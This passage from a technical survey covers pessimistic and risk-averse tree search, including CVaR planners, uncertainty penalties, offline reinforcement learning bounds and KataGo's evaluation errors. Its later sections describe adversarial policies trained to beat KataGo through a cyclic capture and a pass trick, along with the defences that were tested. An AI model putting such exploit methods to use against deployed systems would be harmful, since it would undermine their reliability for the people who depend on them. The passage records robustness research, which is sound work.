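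A second version, W-MCTS (unrelated to the Wasserstein MCTS described earlier), increases the tail cost by a margin that shrinks as 1/√*N(s)*. Zhang and colleagues intend this margin to cover errors in a learned model of the environment. But search visits are simulations from that same model, so the margin corrects for sampling noise and not for model error.

They tested both versions in a driving simulator with four kinds of traffic, averaging over 30 runs. On the highway, the results were:

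| Method | Reward | Cost in the worst 10% | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.695 | 0.573 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 | 0.221 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 | 0.148 |

The other three settings showed the same order, but these numbers are hard to interpret. Adding a limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the ordinary search must have performed far below its potential, and part of the gap may be unrelated to tail risk. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps. Even W-MCTS exceeded the limit if the costs in the table are per step, but if they are totals, ordinary MCTS was already well within it.

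### Robots that are unsure of their own state

A robot with imperfect sensors has to plan from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts three planners to this setting, two of them tree searches. Each planner applies nested CVaR to the values of the beliefs the robot might hold after its next observation. On standard test problems, they had lower tail risk than the ordinary versions.

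Nested CVaR needs many samples. In one of Pariente and Indelman's illustrations, the belief that determines an action's score has only a 1% probability. A planner that samples 20 next beliefs will miss it 82% of the time, and one that samples 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Errors in the estimated tail can also grow by a factor of 1/α at each step, so Pariente and Indelman's error bounds increase roughly as (1/α)<sup>T</sup> over *T* steps, which is a factor of 100,000 after five steps at the 10% level.

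Later in the same year, Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, applied the risk measure to the immediate cost of each step instead. Suppose a robot believes there is a 90% chance that it is on safe ground, where a step costs 0, and a 10% chance that it is near a drop, where a step costs 10. The expected cost of the step is 1, but the 10% CVaR is 10. The new planner uses this CVaR as the cost of the step and averages over what happens afterwards. Any existing planner can do this with a change only to its cost function. The error from sampling future beliefs then no longer depends on α, and the error from approximating each belief contains 1/α only once. But the planner is risk-neutral about later outcomes if the robot knows where it is at each step.

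The main designs differ both in what they store and in what they try to maximise:

| Method | Stored at each action | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNG-MCTS (Bai and colleagues) | Counts of next positions, each with an estimated normal distribution | Average return |
| DMCTS (Hayes and colleagues) | Many running averages of utility | Average utility of the total return |
| Entropic search (Santos and colleagues) | One entropic estimate | Entropic score of the total return |
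| CVaR-MCTS (Zhang and colleagues) | Average reward and tail cost | Average reward within a limit on tail cost |
| CATSO and PATSO (Trinh and colleagues) | Counts of sampled returns | Nested CVaR |

### When a learned evaluator scores the leaves

Trinh and colleagues list neural evaluators and learned models of the environment among the cases their analysis does not cover. If a program runs PATSO with a network instead of rollouts, each sample is a reward plus a value derived from the network's estimates. The stored distribution then describes how those estimates vary across the next positions that chance has produced, but not how far each estimate is from the truth.

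In the following examples, an action leads to one of four equally likely positions, and the program computes the 25% CVaR, which here is the lowest of the four values.

| Evaluator | True values | Estimates | CVaR of estimates | True CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overrates all four equally | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
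| Misses the danger | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Makes scattered errors | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An error shared by all four estimates shifts the whole distribution and changes the score by its full amount. If the evaluator misses the danger, the distribution collapses to a single value and the action looks risk-free. Errors that differ between the estimates lower the score only because they look like chance, and they do so even if the action carries no risk.

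The Dirichlet draw only reweights values already in the record, as the adversary in CVaR does, so it does not help. CATSO's starting counts give some weight to unseen low values, about 9% in total after 1,000 visits with 100 grid points. But this weight shrinks as the search continues, and it is the same for every action with the same number of visits, regardless of how reliable the evaluator is for that action.

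In chess or Go, where chance plays no part, the samples for a move differ only because the search has revised its value for the next position. A low tail then means the search once gave the move a low value, perhaps because it had not yet found the best continuation.

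## When pessimism steers search away from doubtful lines

Given enough time, a search that plans with a learned model settles on the action that is best according to that model. Oren and colleagues point out that this can lead to arbitrarily bad actions wherever the model is inaccurate. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty prevents such choices under three conditions. The reported uncertainty *u* must be at least as large as the evaluator's true error. The penalised value must still be a lower bound after backup to the root. Some good move must also have a small *u*, so that the program has a good alternative.

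### The argument and its bound

Write *q(a)* for the true value of move *a* and *q̂(a)* for its estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than *u(a)*. Let *b* be the truly best move and *p* the move with the highest *q̂* − *u*. Then

$$q(p)\;\ge\;\hat q(p)-u(p)\;\ge\;\hat q(b)-u(b)\;\ge\;q(b)-2u(b).$$

The outer steps hold because no error exceeds *u*, and the middle one holds because *p* has the highest penalised estimate. The pessimistic choice therefore loses at most 2*u(b)*. Half of this is the penalty that the program subtracted from the best move's estimate, and the other half allows for the evaluator having underrated that move. The bound does not depend on the uncertainty of the other moves, so the evaluator can badly misjudge any number of them without weakening the guarantee.

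If the program instead plays the move *g* with the highest plain estimate, the same reasoning bounds the loss by *u(b)* + *u(g)*. The bound now includes the error on *g*, which is likely to be large because of the optimizer's curse.

Here is an example with three moves, in which the evaluator knows little about B:

| Move | Estimate | *u* | Estimate − *u* | True value if B is bad | True value if B is good |
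| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The pessimistic rule plays A and the plain rule plays B. If B is bad, A is the best move, so the plain rule loses 0.18 and the pessimistic rule, whose bound is 0.10, loses nothing. If B is good, the plain rule loses nothing and the pessimistic rule loses 0.32. That loss is within the pessimistic rule's bound, which is now 0.80 because the best move is B, the doubtful one. Pessimism gives the better guarantee only when the best move is less uncertain than the move that looks best.

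The guarantee also concerns the worst case. If B's true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.35 to 1, it averages 0.675, and a player who wants the best average result should choose B. A is the better choice on average only if high, uncertain estimates are mostly overestimates. That is likely when the search has picked B out of many similar moves, and less likely when it had only three to choose from.

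An optimistic rule, which plays the move *o* with the highest *q̂* + *u*, loses at most 2*u(o)*. This bound depends on the uncertainty of the chosen move, whereas the pessimistic rule's bound depends on that of the best move. The optimistic rule suits exploration because the move it chooses is either nearly the best or very uncertain, and trying an uncertain move reduces its *u*.

### The same bound in offline reinforcement learning

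In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, without being able to try actions itself. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved a version of the bound for this setting. They trace much of the difficulty to what they call spurious correlation, a form of the optimizer's curse in which the policy favors actions that, by chance, look better in the data than they are.

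A one-step problem shows how pessimism can steer a policy away from doubtful actions. The average of *N* recorded rewards has a standard error of 1/√*N*. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has 100 recorded rewards, while 20 other actions are worth 0 and have one each. The highest of those 20 single rewards is 1.87 on average. A policy that picks the action with the highest average reward therefore chooses a worthless one about 99.9% of the time. Subtracting three standard errors from each average reduces this to about 1.4%.

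For problems with *H* steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and subtract a penalty Γ each time:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat E\bigl[r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')\bigr]-\Gamma_h(s,a),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

*Ê* is the expectation estimated from the data, *r* the reward and *s′* the next state. (They also keep each value between zero and the largest reward still obtainable.) They call Γ an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, it is at least as large as the error in *Ê* for every state, action and step at once. In that event, the loss compared with the best policy π\* is at most

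$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}E_{\pi^*}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

With one step, this is the bound 2*u(b)* from the three-move example. Over several steps, the penalties add up only along the path the best policy would take. If the data cover this path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* recorded episodes, even if they cover everything else poorly. Jin and colleagues also proved that, in environments with a linear structure, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

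Much of this carries over to planning from one position. In a one-player problem without chance, a program that backs up the highest lower bound at every level loses at most twice the *u* of a single leaf, the one where the best line leaves the tree, provided that the search has evaluated that leaf. Against an opponent, the evaluator has to be reliable about every serious reply to the best move, because a single reply with a large *u* can pull down that move's lower bound. In both cases, the bound on loss covers only one decision, and losses can accumulate over a game.

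With the mean backup, the average of lower bounds over the player's own moves is still a valid, if loose, lower bound, because the player can do at least as well as the average. The average over the opponent's replies may be too high. If two replies have lower bounds of 0.2 and 0.6 and equal visits, the average is 0.4, but the opponent may be able to hold the player to 0.2. The average becomes a valid lower bound only as the search shifts its visits to the opponent's stronger reply.

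Two differences from the offline setting matter more. First, a planner can keep searching a doubtful line and apply the penalty only to its final choice, whereas an offline learner cannot collect more data. Second, Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards and transitions come from the real environment, which lets them derive Γ from the data. A game evaluator often learns from the results of games between imperfect players, and counting examples cannot show whether those results were misleading.

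### A penalised search on recorded data

The clearest test of pessimism inside a tree search comes from *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which penalises disagreement among learned models. Its ablation shows how much depends on that penalty. On the twelve simulated robot tasks, where 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert, the program averaged 74.5 with the penalty and 60.6 without it. (These scores are lower than the program's headline average because the ablation used different code and an older form of penalty.)

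The penalty contributed more than the search did. Replacing the search with ordinary reinforcement learning but keeping the penalty lowered the average only to 71.1. The program also adjusts the weight it gives each model based on how well that model has predicted events so far. Adding this adjustment to an earlier method raised the average from 65.2 to 71.1. It is an alternative to pessimism when some models are right and others wrong, but it cannot help when every model in the ensemble is wrong, so the program also uses a penalty.

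The effect varied with the quality of the recordings. Each row below averages three tasks, one for each simulated robot:

| Recorded behaviour | With penalty | Without penalty | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 29.8 | 22.6 | 7.2 |
| Medium skill | 82.4 | 74.1 | 8.3 |
| Training history up to medium skill | 87.4 | 72.7 | 14.7 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 98.2 | 72.9 | 25.3 |

This pattern is expected if a penalty works by pushing the program back to familiar actions. Those actions include good ones when the recordings contain expert behaviour, but recordings of only random movements still leave the program with a poor policy. However, each row covers only three tasks, and about two thirds of the gain in the last row comes from one of them, a running robot called HalfCheetah, whose score rises from 26.6 to 76.2.

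On four of the twelve tasks, the program did slightly better without the penalty. The largest difference among these was 7.7 points, on a task where scores with the penalty had a standard deviation of 14 across runs. The penalty's average benefit thus comes from large gains on a few tasks, which outweigh small losses on others.

### Searches that seek out doubt

Most other tests of uncertainty in tree search use it optimistically. In *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles*, Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) combined an AlphaZero-style planner with an ensemble of value networks, and in their main tests the planner adds the ensemble's standard deviation to its average. One scoring formula they consider averages *e*<sup>κx</sup> over the ensemble's values *x*, with κ above zero. This is the entropic measure with its sign reversed, so a negative κ would make the formula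 pessimistic.

Their hardest exploration test was a simplified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It has 24 rooms and a single reward in the last, and an attempt ends after 300 steps. They trained each version of the program from dozens of random starting points:

| Version | Runs that found the treasure | Rooms visited on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One value network | 0 of 43 | 4.7 |
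| Ensemble, average only | 2 of 40 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble, average plus standard deviation | 30 of 37 | 17.5 |

The ensemble hardly helped until the planner used the disagreement among its members, so that disagreement must have contained information about where the program lacked experience. In Deep Sea, the grid problem that Oren and colleagues also used, the ensemble's standard deviation started high everywhere and fell in the states that the program had explored. A pessimistic planner needs the same information, but its bound also requires the signal to be at least as large as the error, whereas an explorer can use a signal that only identifies unfamiliar states.

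Miłoś and colleagues used the ensemble differently on randomly generated levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible. Each network voted for a move, and the planner chose the move with the most votes. This solved 89.0% of levels, compared with 84.7% without an ensemble. Voting adds neither a bonus nor a penalty, but they suggest that it may help where some moves are dangerous, since a single network that badly overrates a move has only one vote.

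Researchers have since applied similar methods to language models that solve problems in written steps. The model proposes several next steps, and a second network scores the partial solutions so that the search can keep the best. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that this search helps with few samples but loses its advantage as the number of samples grows. This happened mainly because the scoring network ranked steps wrongly and the search discarded every valid path. These failures were worse on harder problems and on problems unlike the training data.

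Yu, Li and Wang (2025) added an uncertainty estimate to the scoring network and selected steps by a form of Thompson sampling, so that an uncertain step with a mediocre score can still be kept. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at least one of 16 samples was correct for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary search. This measure rewards variety, because one correct solution is enough. The result does not bear on how a program should choose a single answer to submit, which is the choice pessimism is meant for. *PlanU* (2025) also encourages exploration. It stores a distribution of returns for each action and combines it with a measure of how novel the resulting state is.

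*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* includes a real search step where a penalty for uncertainty could have corrected the ranking. The scoring network gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. Subtracting more than 0.61 standard deviations from each score would have put the correct step first. This is a single, selected example. In a broader test on 50 problems, the scores varied more and the search was less accurate when the solutions came from a language model unlike the one that produced the scoring network's training data.

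The method rescores doubtful steps instead of subtracting the uncertainty, and its theoretical argument uses an upper confidence bound. The argument shows that if the search averages more and more samples of the score, the accuracy lost to unfamiliar steps grows more slowly than the length of the solution. The bonus in the proof is √(2 ln *t*/*K*<sub>t</sub>), where *t* is the step number and *K*<sub>t</sub> is the number of samples per candidate. This bonus is the same for every candidate, so it never changes which one the search picks, and the proof supports neither optimism nor pessimism. The improvement comes entirely from the averaging and depends on the assumption that the scores are unbiased.

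### When the reported uncertainty is too small

The bound fails if *u* is smaller than the error on the chosen move, even if *u* covers the error on most other moves. If each of 1,000 leaves has a 99.9% chance of an adequate *u*, and these chances are independent, the chance that every *u* is adequate is only 37%. Jin and colleagues therefore define Γ so that it must hold everywhere at once.

A move can gain a large advantage if its error is understated. Suppose ten moves are equally good and every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, but *u* is 0.2 for nine of the moves and only 0.02 for the tenth. If the program subtracts *u* from each estimate, the tenth move scores highest about 31% of the time, three times as often as it should.

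*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* provides evidence that uncertainty estimates can fail during search. The paper describes a search that explored more continuations where a separate network predicted that the network scoring written reasoning would be unreliable. This uncertainty network did well on held-out examples similar to its training data. But on models trained to follow instructions, the search only matched ordinary beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions. On models trained for reasoning, it did worse than beam search, and the gap grew with more computation. The paper's explanation is that longer searches reach steps unlike the training examples, where both networks fail. This search used uncertainty to explore, but a penalty based on the same signal would have had the same defect.

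An inexact signal can still be useful. If every *u* is too small by a similar factor, a larger multiplier corrects this. A signal that tends to be higher where errors are larger can also improve choices on average, even if it doesn't satisfy the bound. The gains on the robot tasks came from ensemble disagreement, which had no guarantee of covering the error. But neither point helps where the error is large and *u* is near zero, as in some Go positions, because no multiplier can turn a zero into a useful penalty.

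A developer can also check the signal on positions that the search reached, instead of a random sample from the training data. When the rules are known, the developer can compare the evaluator's estimates with the results of finished games or much deeper searches. The developer has to repeat the check after adding the penalty, since the penalised search will reach different positions.

### When every option is doubtful

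If all moves have the same *u*, the pessimistic rule makes the same choice as the plain rule and has the same bound of 2*u*, so the penalty gives no protection.

The choice is harder when the uncertainties are large but unequal. Suppose one move is worth 0.55 ± 0.30 and the other 0.70 ± 0.50, on a scale where values can fall below zero. Their lower bounds are 0.25 and 0.20, so the program picks the first move, giving up 0.15 of estimated value for a lower bound only 0.05 higher. It could still lose heavily with either move, and a small error in either *u* would reverse the choice.

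For offline learning, Jin and colleagues argue that part of this loss is unavoidable, because no algorithm can recover information about the best policy that the data don't contain. A planner has more options. It can spend its remaining time searching the doubtful moves, which may lower their *u*, or fall back on a safe default action if the problem has one, such as stopping a vehicle. It may also be able to avoid the position. A line that leads only to doubtful moves has a low backed-up bound, so a pessimistic planner several moves earlier will prefer a line that keeps a reliable move available. This works only if the search is deep enough to reach the doubtful moves.

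### How large the penalty should be

A program usually subtracts β*u* and leaves β to the developer. If the true errors are at most *k* times the reported *u*, the derivation of the bound gives

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;(\beta+k)\,u(b)+(k-\beta)\,u(p),$$

where *b* is again the best move and *p* the move that the program plays. With β = 0 this is the bound for the plain rule, and with β = *k* the uncertainty of the chosen move drops out. The next table uses *k* = 1 and two moves, one with an uncertainty of 0.05 and one with 0.40. It shows how much the program can lose by playing the wrong one.

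| β | Best move is the reliable one | Best move is the doubtful one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.15 |

A higher β protects better against overrated moves but loses more when a doubtful move is the best one. (At β = 2 the formula gives a negative number for the reliable move, so the program cannot make that mistake.) The right value therefore depends on how often doubtful moves turn out well, which differs between a game opening full of unexplored ideas and a car approaching a junction.

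Theory is of little practical help in choosing β. For linear environments, Jin and colleagues set β to a constant times *dH*√ln(2*dHK*/ξ), where *d* is the number of features. With ten features, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, β is about 800 times the constant. If the constant is 1, an action with 1,000 examples gets a penalty of about 25, although the total reward cannot exceed 20. Every action then has a value of zero, so the program cannot distinguish between them.

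Some of this excess is avoidable. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews penalties based on the outcome's estimated variance instead of its largest possible range. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the penalty for an action with *n* examples from *H*/√*n* to the outcome's standard deviation divided by √*n*. In a 20-step problem with 100 examples and a standard deviation of 2, the penalty falls from 2 to 0.2. Both penalties are valid under the theory's assumptions, but a search using the smaller one rejects far fewer good actions.

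In practice, developers tune β by comparing results at different settings. A game program can do this by playing thousands of matches, but an offline learner cannot test its policy without leaving the recorded data. How much the setting matters also depends on the rest of the program. On the robot tasks, removing the penalty lowered the average score by 13.9 points for the main version, but by only 6.6 points for a version that trained its policy to imitate the search's choices.

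### Training on doubtful positions

A program that always avoids doubtful positions never learns to evaluate them. This matters most in self-play, where the program's own games become its training data. The program can then use the same uncertainty estimate to choose positions to play more often instead of avoiding them.

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Go program that identifies highly uncertain positions in its own games and starts new games from them with moves that the search had ranked just below its first choice. It then combines the results of these variations to give the network a less noisy training value for the position. Ten variations per game worked best. Compared with ordinary AlphaZero training, the method improved sample efficiency by 58.5% on the 9×9 board early in training and by 47.3% on the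 full board late in training. Part of this gain may come from the less noisy training values rather than from the choice of positions.

A program can seek out doubtful lines in training and still avoid them in play, because a bad result in a training game does little harm and gives the network something to learn from. Oren and colleagues warn that the move probabilities have to match the purpose of the search. A network trained only to predict good moves assigns low prior probabilities to exploratory moves, so their program trains a second set of probabilities for exploration. A pessimistic search would have the reverse problem if it used probabilities from exploratory games, because the prior would keep directing visits to the moves that the penalty is meant to avoid.

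## When the evaluator is confident and wrong

A pessimistic rule lowers a value only where some signal indicates uncertainty. If the evaluator is wrong about a position and every uncertainty signal is low, the rule leaves the error almost unchanged. It can even make play worse by steering the program away from a better move that looks less certain. Go and chess are useful for finding such errors because exact solvers can give the true value of some positions, and researchers have trained opponents to find positions that strong programs evaluate incorrectly.

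### Two failures in numbers

Take a line that is lost, so that its true value is 0. The evaluations below it average 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The program subtracts five standard errors, as KataGo does when it chooses its final move:

| Visits | Five standard errors | Lower bound | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.938 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.948 | 0 |

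More search makes the bound worse, because the average stays wrong while the margin subtracted from it shrinks. Suppose a sound alternative has a lower bound of 0.70. To rank the lost line below it, the program would have to subtract 100 standard errors from the lost line's average at 400 visits and 500 at 10,000.

Treating the errors as fully shared stops the margin from shrinking, but the margin is still too small. If the program assumes a typical error of 0.05 for every leaf and subtracts five times that amount, the line still scores 0.70 at any number of visits.

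The penalty doesn't help in that example, but in the next one it causes the mistake. A sound move with a true value of 0.65 has an estimate of 0.62 and a reported uncertainty of 0.15, perhaps because it starts a fight. A second move is a trap with a true value of 0.10. It leads to a calm position that the evaluator misjudges, with an estimate of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.02.

| Penalty multiplier β | Sound move | Trap | Choice |
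| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Sound move |
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.598 | Sound move |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.590 | Trap |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 | Trap |
| 5 | −0.13 | 0.50 | Trap |

With the plain average, the program chooses correctly. Any β above about 0.15 reverses the choice, and the program loses 0.55. The trap's real error is 25 times its reported uncertainty, so the guarantee from the previous section does not apply, and a larger β only increases the margin in favor of the wrong choice.

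Whether a penalty hurts on average depends on how common such traps are. Imagine many decisions between a doubtful 0.62 and a confident 0.60. Let *d* be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the doubtful moves, and *p* the share of confident moves that are traps worth 0.10, with the rest worth their estimates. The confident moves are then worth 0.60 − 0.5*p* on average and the doubtful ones 0.62 − *d*, so the penalty pays only if

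$$d>0.02+0.5\,p.$$

With one trap in a hundred, a pessimistic backup helps if the evaluator overrates doubtful moves by more than 0.025. With one trap in two, the threshold is 0.27.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Late in a game of Go, the contested parts of the board often stop affecting one another. An exact solver can then analyze each area as a separate small game and compare what a move gains in each. If the gains cannot be ranked directly, it searches among the best candidates. Husna and Müller compared KataGo's answers with those of a solver that handles puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves.

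Husna and Müller started from 22 problems in Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White is to play and wins by half a point with perfect play. A modified version of each problem walls off the contested areas clearly enough for the solver. To get more positions, they played out nine of the modified problems perfectly and kept the position after each move ("perfect games"). They also took positions made from parts of problem C.11. A move counts as correct if it preserves the best achievable result.

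| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, whereas the full problems have one or two. But a single mistake is still enough to lose. KataGo, using the strong network and 500 visits per move, won from 90.8% of the perfect-game positions when it played them out against the solver.

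Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network kept improving on most sets but reached only about 60% on the full problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. They suggest that choosing correctly in several positions was largely a matter of chance, even in large searches. With 22 problems in a set, one position changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the decline may come from very few positions. Still, if the network's errors were independent, large searches should have averaged them out.

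KataGo failed in different ways on two positions that were searched past 200,000 visits. In the original problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. KataGo first favoured J13, which had a high prior, and later F11, which had a low one. K1's value rose for a while and then fell again. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11, a losing move. The average and the lower bound of every move stayed below 0.4, so the evaluator was underrating the winning move. A penalty would lower K1's value further, so it could help only if it lowered the values of the losing moves even more.

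The modified problem C.11 has four winning moves. From about 1,600 visits, KataGo chose one of them, P9. In a longer search, P9's value declined and KataGo switched to the losing move C5. The averages and lower bounds of the losing moves all remained high, and Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo could not distinguish winning moves from losing ones here. Choosing by the lower bound makes almost no difference in a search this long, because the bound is so close to the average.

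The difficult puzzles contain long corridors, narrow strips of territory whose moves differ only slightly in value. Husna and Müller found that the network had not learned these differences and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. They also checked 125 perfect-game positions in which one kind of move gains more than every other. With 100 visits, the strong network preserved the win or the best result in 97.6% of them, but chose a move with the largest gain in only 85.0%. The program is far stronger than any human, but corridors stay on the board for many moves. Its network therefore probably repeats the same misjudgement at leaves throughout the tree, which is the shared error in the arithmetic above.

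### Search that abandons a correct move

In C.11, a longer search replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Search can also replace the network's correct first guess with a wrong move. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, looked for such cases in chess endgames with three or four pieces, where tablebases record the exact result of every position. They tested Lc0 on about 20.7 million positions and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

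The strong network's highest-prior move was a mistake in 47,586 positions, and a search of 400 simulations cut that number to 714. The remaining mistakes in the queen-against-rook endgame, which were examined in detail, all occurred in positions where the decisive result was many moves away.

In one of their examples, each side has a king and a single pawn. The pawn move d4 wins, while the king move Kb3 only draws. The network gave d4 a slightly higher prior (0.356 against 0.348), so without search Lc0 would have played it. But the network's value for the position after Kb3 was higher (0.146 against 0.105, on Lc0's scale from −1 to 1), so the search chose Kb3 in every test up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200, the tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and d4's average value jumped. Lc0 played d4 from 2,700 simulations onwards.

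Before that jump, Kb3 had the higher average and presumably more visits. A lower confidence bound would therefore still have ranked Kb3 above d4, unless Kb3's evaluations varied much more than d4's. The search got the right answer by finding the win, and a penalty that slowed its visits to d4 would have delayed that.

In another position from Haque and colleagues, the network and the search both ranked a drawing king move highest, and Lc0 switched to a winning one only after about 12,000 simulations. In all the endgames they analysed, a deep enough search eventually overcame the evaluator's error. With four pieces on the board, a few thousand simulations can reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, but 200,000 visits did not reach such positions in the hard Go puzzles.

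### An opponent trained to find the errors

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to defeat KataGo, whereas the puzzles and endgames above were not chosen to defeat a particular program. Their adversary is a small network that learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. When the adversary searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Training the strongest adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

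The adversary wins with what is now called the cyclic attack. It builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player of modest strength can see the danger and save the ring, often by capturing the small group inside, and amateurs beat the adversary easily. KataGo usually does not:

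| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman in ordinary games with a few hundred visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed far more gradually.

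A pessimistic score can fall only slightly below such a high average. Suppose the evaluations below a move average 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their standard deviation can be at most 0.10, so after 4,096 visits, subtracting five standard errors lowers the score by no more than 0.008. The worst 10% of evaluations must average at least 0.90, because the evaluations fall short of 1 by only 0.01 on average. No score based on the spread of these evaluations could have marked the move as seriously dangerous.

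An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues produced an even larger error but was much easier to stop. The adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while it was behind under the game's scoring rules. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. In 250 such games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo won three of the games and lost the others on the next move, by about 86 points on average. The attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, because even a tiny search can reach the second pass and replace the network's estimate with the exact result.

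The cyclic capture lies further ahead. An expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games, each the victim's last chance to save the game. KataGo, the victim, had missed all ten chances with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of the positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. However, these games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against up to 131,072. In its wins against ten million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

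### Defences, and the settings behind them

KataGo's default root choice already uses a lower confidence bound, but Wang and colleagues describe its final choice as a random draw weighted by visit counts, so their win rates are evidence mainly about ordinary search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested their attacks against victims that chose moves by the lower bound and also used KataGo's weighting of evaluations by predicted error and its correction for recurring errors. The cyclic attack works against a program with all three devices.

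The attackers did not run the same victim with and without the lower bound, so its separate effect is unknown, though it seems to have one. KataGo's training settings leave the rule off, and the attackers noticed a large gap between their results in training and in evaluation. They narrowed the gap by turning the rule on during training. The rule probably made the victim harder to beat for adversaries that had never faced it, but adversaries that trained against it still learned to win.

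Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, none of which changes the backup:

- *Practice positions.* Since December 2022, KataGo's own training has started a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- *Repeated rounds.* Over nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim.
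- *A different architecture.* They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a locally learned rule for judging groups might fail on large rings.

After each defence, they trained a new adversary against the finished program:

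| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training, as a share of the victim's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

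(The last share is so large because the transformer had only a brief training run of its own.)

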